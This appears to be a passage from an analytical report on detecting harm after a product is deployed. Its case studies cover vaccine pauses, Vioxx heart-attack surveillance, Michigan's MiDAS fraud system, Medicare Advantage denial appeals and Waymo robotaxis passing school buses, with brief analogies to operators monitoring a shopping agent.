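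Replacements reached the US market only in 2006 and 2008, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each, according to Mini-Sentinel's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) found that one of them, RotaTeq, causes about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses. That is roughly a tenth of the risk from RotaShield. The US decision thus led to a safer vaccine, but the delay harmed mainly children in other countries.

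Restricting the first dose to young infants might have kept some of the vaccine's benefit. Kombo and colleagues report preliminary data showing a similar relative risk at every age of first vaccination. Since intussusception is naturally rarest in the youngest infants, giving the first dose early would have caused fewer extra cases. Researchers were still debating the role of age years later, as the reading list in WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* shows.

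The Janssen pause lasted ten days. Americans had received about 8 million doses in the previous six weeks, so at that pace they missed roughly 1.9 million. In the CDC model that MacNeil and colleagues present, 9.8 million doses over six months would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause 26 clotting cases. At the same rates, 1.9 million doses would prevent about 110 to 280 deaths and cause five clotting cases. The pause probably led to far fewer deaths than that, because people who missed a dose could have one later or choose another vaccine. This was harder for some homeless and homebound people, for whom local programmes had especially used Janssen's single dose because they are hard to reach a second time.

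The damage to trust may have lasted longer than the pause. The share of adults willing to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within days, and Americans received only 6 million doses of it in the four months after the pause. The pause explains only part of the fall, because other vaccines were becoming easier to get and news of fatal clots would have put people off even without a pause. Survey results were mixed on how the pause affected willingness to get COVID-19 vaccines in general. In one survey, 40% of respondents were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, while in another, about half of unvaccinated people were less likely to accept any brand.

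It is also unclear how much the warning helped patients. Among people with the syndrome, 5 of 39 vaccinated before the pause died, compared with 3 of 15 vaccinated afterwards. Oliver and colleagues suggest that severe cases progress too quickly for better treatment to make much difference. The numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, but they are a reason not to rely on a warning instead of reducing exposure.

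The case for pausing early depends on being able to resume, and the two agencies made resuming easier by saying from the start what they were waiting for. CDC tied the RotaShield pause to studies due before November. The committee first met to discuss the Janssen vaccine one day after that pause began. An agent's operator often loses less by pausing than either vaccine programme did, because it can return to the previous version and keep serving shoppers.

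An operator can still learn a lot from its agent's past purchases after pausing the agent completely. The studies that confirmed the danger of RotaShield examined infants who had received it before its suspension in July 1999. Similarly, an operator that stops its agent after 300,000 purchases can contact a random sample of the buyers and ask whether anything went wrong, without waiting for them to complain.

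## Rofecoxib (Vioxx): a common harm that reports did not reveal

The painkiller rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack. It was on sale from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. Six reports were enough to pause the Janssen vaccine because almost nobody gets that kind of clot by coincidence, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, whatever they take for the pain. When a harm is already common, investigators can learn little about its cause from individual cases. To find the extra cases, they have to compare people who were exposed with similar people who were not.

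### Two trials, four years apart

Rofecoxib is a COX-2 inhibitor, a painkiller that harms the stomach less than older drugs such as naproxen. In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, at least twice the standard dose, for a median of nine months. The FDA received the results in June 2000. The rofecoxib group had five times as many heart attacks, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, give the rates as 0.5% and 0.1%, or about 20 people compared with 4.

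Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not rule this out. For this protection alone to explain a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, a very large effect for a painkiller. But there were only about 24 heart attacks in total, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7, in which case naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40%.

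Studies disagreed about whether naproxen protects against heart attacks. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) lists three earlier studies that found a protective effect and three that found none. Its own data showed a slightly higher risk among naproxen users.

One team also looked for the harm in the records of Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The team compared people taking COX-2 inhibitors with people taking older painkillers and with people taking neither (Relias Media, *A Modern Day Faustus*). Those who took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day for more than five days were 70% more likely to develop serious heart disease than non-users (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Linked to Increased Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, 2002). The comparison with non-users did not involve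 naproxen, but doctors had chosen who got rofecoxib, so its users may have been sicker to begin with.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide after APPROVe, a trial it ran to test whether the drug prevents colon polyps. The 2,586 patients took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for up to three years. The rofecoxib group had 45 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and the placebo group had 25. Merck had explained the VIGOR results by saying that the comparison drug protected the heart, but a placebo could not have done so.

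### How many people were harmed

Graham and colleagues studied 1.4 million members of the health plan Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers between 1999 and 2001. They compared 8,143 members who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with 31,496 similar members who did not. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users as for users of celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor. At high doses of rofecoxib the ratio was 3.58, with a confidence interval of 1.27 to 10.11, but only ten of the members who had these events took a high dose.

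For a national estimate, Graham and colleagues used the larger risks from Merck's own trials, a fivefold risk at high doses and a doubled risk at standard ones. Pharmacies had filled 106.7 million US prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. Among comparable patients not taking rofecoxib, between 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 had a heart attack each year. Graham and colleagues arrived at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. That range implies about 7.3 million patient-years of treatment, or 25 days per prescription. The lower end is then

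$$7{,}300{,}000 \times 0.0079 \times (0.176 \times 4 + 0.824 \times 1) \approx 88{,}000.$$

The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. In the Kaiser data, the odds were 3 times as high at high doses and 1.23 times as high at standard doses as in people who had stopped taking painkillers more than 60 days earlier. With those figures, the same formula gives roughly 31,000 to 50,000 extra cases, though the increase at standard doses could be due to chance.

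Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* described two problems with the Kaiser study. The researchers had corrected an error in who qualified for it, which left a relative risk of 1.34 for all doses combined. The study was also too small to show whether risk depended on how long people took the drug. This matters because the difference in APPROVe became statistically significant only after 18 months. If the increased risk began that late, most short-term users faced no extra risk and the national estimate is far too high.

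Graham and colleagues replied that APPROVe had too few early events to show a difference, and that the two groups in VIGOR began to diverge after one month. Later British data support them. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) found a raised risk in patients who had taken the drug for only three to six months. The cardiologist Eric Topol, one of Merck's main critics, wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that tens of thousands of people may have been harmed, and the evidence does not allow a much more precise estimate.

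### Why doctors did not suspect the drug

Suppose a doctor has 50 patients on rofecoxib, and ten in 1,000 such patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug. At that rate, the doctor would see one heart attack among them every two years on average. If the drug doubles the risk, the doctor sees one a year. Nobody could notice that difference in a single practice, but across millions of patients it adds up to tens of thousands of extra heart attacks.

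Doctors could also attribute a heart attack to the patient's existing heart disease. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (2005) found that doctors who chose the drug to protect patients' stomachs were unintentionally giving it to many people who already had heart disease. When such a patient had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to blame a painkiller, let alone report the case. This underreporting is worse than the general kind described earlier because it affects exactly the harm in question.

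### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators do not depend entirely on doctors' suspicions. They also screen their databases with disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an illness appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the main measures. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio. If $a$ of a drug's reports mention the illness and $b$ do not, and the corresponding numbers for all other drugs are $c$ and $d$, then

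$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}.$$

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a painkiller mention heart attack, compared with 2,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 3% and 2%, so the ratio is 1.5. A customary rule flags a drug only if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how unlikely the difference is to arise by chance, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the rule does not flag the drug because the ratio is too low.

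Another common rule requires only that the 95% confidence interval lie above 1. The interval here runs from 1.05 to 2.14, so rofecoxib would narrowly meet this rule. The laxer rule also flags more drugs that are harmless, and experts have to review each flagged drug by hand.

A rare illness would be much easier to spot. If only 20 of 100,000 reports about other drugs mentioned liver failure, ten such reports among the painkiller's 1,000 would give a ratio of 50. The painkiller in the example also has ten extra heart attack reports, but 20 were expected anyway, so the ratio is only 1.5.

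Like VAERS, these databases lack a count of the people exposed, so the ratio divides by all of the drug's reports instead of by the number of its users. Reports unrelated to heart attacks therefore change the ratio, as the table shows. The painkiller has 30 heart attack reports in every row.

| Situation | All reports about the painkiller | Heart attack share for other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
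| Original example | 1,000 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 250 fewer reports of stomach trouble | 750 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 500 extra reports of rashes | 1,500 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Comparison without one heavily reported drug | 1,000 | 1.05% | 2.85 |

In the second row, the painkiller reaches the threshold only because it is gentler on the stomach. An agent's operator would make the same mistake if they tracked each complaint type's share of all complaints instead of the number of complaints per purchase.

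The last row illustrates masking, in which reports about one drug hide a signal about another. In this row, a single drug with 5,000 reports in total accounts for half of the 2,000 heart attack reports about other drugs. It raises the expected share of heart attack reports, so the painkiller's share looks normal. Analysts can check for masking by repeating the calculation without the drug suspected of causing it. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects illnesses that people rarely report. Masking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason heart attacks on rofecoxib attracted so little attention.

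### What the reports contained

Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's global database for reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. A measure similar to the proportional reporting ratio crossed its threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, around the time of the withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93% of the heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but the reports came in afterwards.

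Their search found no reports before late 2003, which is hard to believe. It used only three narrow terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and may have missed reports filed simply as "myocardial infarction". *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of US reports about rofecoxib from its launch in 1999. After VIGOR was published, the number of reports from doctors stayed the same, while reports from lawyers increased.

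In *Was the thrombotic risk of rofecoxib predictible from the French Pharmacovigilance Database* (2008), Sommet, Grolleau and colleagues argue that a signal was available in France by the end of 2001. The odds that a report mentioned a serious arterial clot, including a heart attack, were 4.2 times as high for rofecoxib as for other drugs. However, they sorted the reports by when patients fell ill and included every report filed by the end of 2006. Some reports of illnesses in 2001 may have arrived only after the withdrawal, so the analysis does not establish what a French official could have seen at the time.

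Sommet and colleagues also describe analyses from other countries. UK reports did not differ significantly from what was expected. In 2002 Canadian officials had 68 reports of heart and circulatory problems for rofecoxib and 70 for celecoxib, and could not draw a firm conclusion. At best, these reports gave a reason to investigate.

### Looking for the harm in health records

Hospital and insurance records include heart attacks even when nobody blames a drug for them, and they show how many people were taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues retrospectively applied active surveillance to European records covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent among patients on rofecoxib as among people not taking it. The method did not correct for differences in patients' health, which may explain part of the gap. The ratio later settled at about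 2.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British records. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who did not, and the link with rofecoxib became statistically significant after three years of sales. The second, a case-crossover method, compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as their genes, and it detected the risk after two years. But it exaggerates risk when a drug is becoming more popular, because patients are then more likely to be taking it just before the event than earlier, even if it is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study that could have detected the link with heart attacks after a year and a half.

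None of these methods would clearly have revealed the harm sooner than VIGOR, whose results reached the FDA 13 months after rofecoxib went on sale. Patadia and colleagues add that records may take six months to a year to become available. Records could still have been very useful in 2001, because researchers could have used them to compare rofecoxib users with people not taking naproxen.

In 2007 the US Congress required the FDA to build an active surveillance system, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and return only totals. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the FDA used Sentinel's main component to evaluate 133 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021, and had closed 54 of them with a regulatory decision. An analysis often takes months instead of years, according to the Sentinel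 Initiative. Before ordering a manufacturer to run a study, the FDA must check whether Sentinel can answer the safety question. By October 2026, Sentinel was routinely supporting regulatory decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*.

Sentinel has been better at checking suspected harms than at finding new ones. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* noted in the system's early years that the FDA had used it only to track harms it already suspected. Finding unknown harms is harder than the rofecoxib studies suggest, because their researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that success with well-known past harms may not carry over to routine use. Records also describe patients' health imperfectly, so a drug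 that doctors give to sicker people can look dangerous when it is not.

There is also no good evidence that regulators now act sooner. The 2007 law also gave the FDA more power to require studies and change labels. *Postmarket drug safety-related actions* examined 560 new drugs, 130 of which later led to a withdrawal, a serious new warning or another safety notice. The law made no statistically significant difference to the time before the first such action, AJMC reports. This result covers the whole law, not Sentinel alone, and does not count the cases where Sentinel showed a suspicion to be unfounded.

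### Slow data and slow action

Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months. For the first 13, the problem was that data arrived slowly, and the FDA did not yet have the VIGOR results. For the other 51, Merck and the FDA had results from a randomized trial with a fivefold difference in heart attacks. A faster reporting system would have done little to shorten that second period.

After VIGOR, the FDA wanted to add a warning about heart risks to the label. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, writes that industry objections led to more than a year of negotiations. In April 2002 the information went into the less prominent "precautions" section, which described its clinical significance as unknown. Meanwhile, use kept growing. In the European records, patients took more rofecoxib in the first three months of 2004 than in all of 2000.

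Merck maintained that naproxen explained the VIGOR result and that the studies of patient records were flawed, and it withdrew the drug voluntarily once a placebo-controlled trial showed a risk. This defence has some merit, because VIGOR was ambiguous and studies of records can mislead. Topol accused Merck of putting sales ahead of its concern about the heart risk, and held the FDA's leaders jointly responsible for failing to act. Lexchin also cites a case study of rofecoxib trials in Alzheimer's patients as an example of companies being slow to give the FDA data on deaths. When a company holds back data, it looks to the regulator as if the evidence was slow to emerge, although the company was slow to act.

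The uncertainty about naproxen justified running another trial more than it justified leaving sales unrestricted in the meantime. Merck and the FDA also had options short of a full withdrawal. VIGOR had tested the 50 mg dose, and high doses made up less than a fifth of US prescriptions. Under Graham and colleagues' assumptions, those prescriptions caused 46% of the extra heart disease. Stopping only high doses in 2000 could have prevented nearly half of the later harm while most patients kept taking the drug.

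An agent's developers may offer its operator a defence much like Merck's. Suppose price checks show that a new version of the shopping agent overpays more often than a competitor's agent, and the developers reply that the competitor's agent is unusually good at finding bargains. The operator can test this by running the side-by-side comparison described earlier between the new version and its own previous version. Until the results are in, the operator can limit the new version to inexpensive purchases.

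## Automated denials reversed on appeal

A wrongly denied benefit can be easier to identify than a heart attack caused by a painkiller. The heart attack looks like any other, but a person denied a benefit can appeal, and someone then has to review the decision. A successful appeal still reveals the harm late, and only for people who appeal.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find unemployment benefit fraud. The system cost $52 million and removed human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how MiDAS automatically looked for signs of fraud, charged people with misrepresentation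 and demanded repayment. Michigan had the highest penalties in the country, and Government Technology reports that the state collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

MiDAS could flag ordinary differences in record-keeping as fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report her income weekly, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin paid some of the penalties, lost a tax refund, and learned the details of the accusation only at the very end.

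The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $500 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging assigns $231 to each of the 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have hidden income in the seven weeks when they earned nothing.

### Warnings before and after the change

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS starts to issue fraud findings |
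| Before August 2014 | Officials should have known of a data problem, according to records released later |
| August 2015 | The agency ends automatic findings and leaves the decision to staff |
| February 2016 | The state auditor reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud |
| April 2016 | The auditor reports that the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014 |
| December 2016 | A partial review finds that 93% of the findings examined were wrong |
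| August 2017 | The agency completes a wider review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| January 2024 | A court approves a $20 million settlement |

The introduction of MiDAS caused an immediate spike in fraud claims, according to a December 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database. The spike was an early signal, but a system that was good at catching fraud would have caused one too. The errors also brought in money. The agency's contingent fund, which consists mostly of fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, though any growth before October 2013 predates MiDAS. The same week the report came out, the legislature passed a bill to use $10 million of the fund to balance the state budget.

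Appeals should have shown which explanation of the spike was right. When people did appeal, the finding of fraud was rarely upheld. But Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 so inadequate that accused people could not appeal in time. The inadequate notices therefore prevented appeals that would have exposed the agency's errors.

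The agency ended automatic findings before the auditor published either report, so neither report triggered the pull-back. The pull-back applied only to new cases. More than a year later, the state had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people but still had not reviewed about 30,000 earlier findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that US Representative Sander Levin called for a review of all of them.

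### Reviewing the cases nobody had appealed

MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by August 2015. The first review covered 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93.5%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 it had reviewed another 14,454 cases and reversed 47.5% of them, a much smaller share.

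The difference probably reflects how much people were involved in the original decisions. MIRS News Service reports that the completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the accused had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the findings MiDAS had made alone, and still reversed 44% of those in which an investigator had also been involved. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the system may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators.

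People who appealed defeated the finding about 92% of the time. Appeals alone cannot show how strong a case the people who did not appeal had, but these results show that it was almost as strong when MiDAS had acted alone. More of these people had missed their chance to appeal, or had not known how, than had accepted a correct decision.

The reversal rate is an imprecise measure of how many claimants were innocent. In 72% of the reversals announced in May 2017, the original finding rested on quarterly averages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often did not. Lack of proof is a good reason to cancel a fraud penalty, but some of these claimants may still have committed fraud.

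Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covers about 3,000 people. The agency's review reached far more people and reversed nearly 44,000 findings. An observer who counted only successful plaintiffs would have waited more than eight years after the pull-back to see a small fraction of the harm.

### What a reversal rate can establish

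Michigan eventually examined the cases that nobody had appealed, but nobody does this for most denials of health care in the United States. More than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay.

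In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. But the appeals say nothing directly about the other 88.5%. Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $q$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of the remaining denials that the insurer would have overturned if somebody had appealed. The share of all denials that would be overturned is then

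$$E = aq + (1-a)u.$$

The insurers' figures give $a$ and $q$ but not $u$. $E$ is about 9% if none of the unappealed denials would have been reversed ($u=0$) and about 98% if all of them would have been ($u=1$). This range is $1-a$ wide, so only more appeals would narrow it, though a higher success rate would shift it upward.

The table applies the formula to three types of care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the figures.

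| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as those over rehabilitation, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. On these figures alone, insurers could be making more mistakes about rehabilitation than about nursing facilities.

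Newer data are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of appealed denials. Insurers now have to publish the percentage of successful appeals but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate a range from these figures. The fall from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 does not show that decisions improved, because the 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and includes urgent requests, and KFF weighted the 2025 figure by each insurer's enrolment.

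### A reversal is not always an error

Even the lower end of each range counts reversals, and a reversal does not always mean the denial was a mistake. A doctor may have left a document out of the first request and added it on appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times. AHIP, which represents insurers, said the Inspector General had ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

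Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public star rating falls if the reviewer overturns the denial. When few people appeal, approving the care may cost the insurer less than risking its rating. Medicaid and the insurance marketplaces have no such automatic review, and insurers there overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. The difference from Medicare Advantage may reflect the automatic review, but the programmes also cover different patients.

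Reviewers can also err in the other direction by upholding a wrong denial. Even patients who win their appeals have had to wait. For the three types of care in the table, the first denial delayed treatment by an average of five to six days, whatever the reason for the reversal.

### Evidence about the denials nobody contested

Random re-review is the most direct way to narrow the range. Suppose independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found that half should be overturned. The margin of error for unappealed denials would be about five percentage points. Combining this result with the known 2024 appeal outcomes would put the share of all denials that deserve reversal between 49% and 58%, instead of between 9% and 98%. The sample can be this small even though there are 3.6 million unappealed denials, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample.

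The Inspector General did something similar in a 2022 report. Its reviewers examined a random sample of denials from June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and judged that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is near the bottom of the range and far below the success rate of appeals. The gap suggests that people with good cases appeal more often, or that many appeals succeed because of new documents or lenient reviewers. The sample covered many kinds of care, so the error rate for nursing facilities could still be much higher.

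If only people with strong cases appealed, a rise in appeals should bring in weaker cases and lower the success rate. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. The additional appeals must have succeeded about as often as the earlier ones, unless the insurers' decisions or the mix of services changed. Comparisons between insurers are also inconclusive. Kaiser members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, the lowest share of any large insurer, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51%.

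An insurer could get a better answer from an experiment that offers a random group of patients help with their appeals, such as a completed form and a phone call. Suppose this raises the share who appeal from 11.5% to 30%, and the share of all denials overturned from 9.3% to 20%. The extra appeals then succeed 58% of the time, which is direct evidence about people who would not have appealed without help. The range for all denials also narrows to between 20% and 90%.

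Differences in denial rates between decision-makers can show which denials to review first. The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all requests for nursing facilities in June 2024. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. NaviHealth may have received weaker requests, but a high denial rate together with a high overturn rate is a good reason to re-examine a sample of its denials. The denial rate is also available immediately, without waiting for appeals.

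### Why harder appeals improve the record

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 115 and win 93, so the insurer reverses 9.3% of its denials. It then shortens the appeal deadline and adds a form, and the number of appeals halves. If patients still win at the same rate, they win about 46, and the insurer reverses 4.6%. Its decisions are no better or worse than before, but a regulator tracking the number of reversals would see it fall by half, which would look like an improvement. Refunds can lower a merchant's dispute ratio in much the same way.

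The success rate of appeals may stay at 81% even when fewer people appeal, or rise if only people with very strong cases persist. An operator therefore needs to track the share of people who appeal as well as the share of appeals that succeed. A fall in appeals after a change to the notice, the deadline or the form is a warning that appeals may have become a less reliable signal of harm.

Patients may also have to win more than one appeal to keep their coverage. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many nursing-facility patients successfully appealed a notice ending their coverage and then received another. A frail patient may give up each time a new notice arrives, and the latest denial then stands even if the patient won every earlier appeal.

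### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known case about automated denials in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

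The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. With so few appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%, so the appeal results do not establish the "90% error rate" reported in news stories. The figures do support the plaintiffs' other point, that an insurer could profit from wrong denials because almost nobody contests them.

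The Inspector General's figures are not enough to settle the matter either, because they cover requests to enter a facility, whereas Lokken's family objected to the end of a stay that had already begun. The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare for the number of notices ending nursing-facility stays, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded. Those figures would at least allow an estimate for decisions to end a stay.

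UnitedHealthcare and the other large insurers told the Senate subcommittee that human reviewers make all final denials. The subcommittee replied that staff may have felt pressure to follow the machine's recommendations. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. A reviewer facing that target has little freedom to disagree. Michigan's investigators show that human involvement does not guarantee a sound decision.

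The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that those claims are based on plan documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would decide coverage. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a broad set of documents about its automated claims process, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

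The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026), argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond that courts cannot award damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgement.

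A verdict may not show how often the denials were wrong, because the contract claims depend on who made the decisions, and a physician can also make a bad decision. The documents that UnitedHealthcare has to produce could be more informative if they allow experts to re-examine denials that patients never appealed.

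## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

From August 2025, self-driving taxis from Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In one case, a student was still in the road. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to wait until it moves off. Cameras on the buses recorded the taxis' mistakes whether or not anyone complained.

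### Complete records that nobody sorted

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, and the district mails a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Nearly all violations of this kind were probably reported. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had told the district nothing about Waymo.

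Even so, the district took weeks to see a pattern. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district mailed more than 6,700 citations that autumn, so Waymo's 19 were about three in every thousand. Sorting citations by owner has little use for human drivers, since the citations mostly go to different people, but Waymo's cars share their software, so citations to several cars are repeated evidence about one driver. The district reviewed its footage only after a bystander's video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus on 22 September. By 29 October, the district was asking Waymo for $2,100 in unpaid fines.

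The Atlanta video also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, to open an inquiry. The agency had only one media report. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very probably happened before, and the Austin footage confirmed this.

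Most of the dates below come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the January violation.

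| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts in Austin, and bus cameras record a first violation within the week |
| Mid-September | Waymo puts a software release dated 20 August into wide use |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 25 September | Waymo incurs the first of 12 citations that it later links to the new release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
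| 29 October | The district, with 12 violations on record, writes to Waymo |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | The district, now with 19 violations, asks Waymo to stop driving during bus hours |
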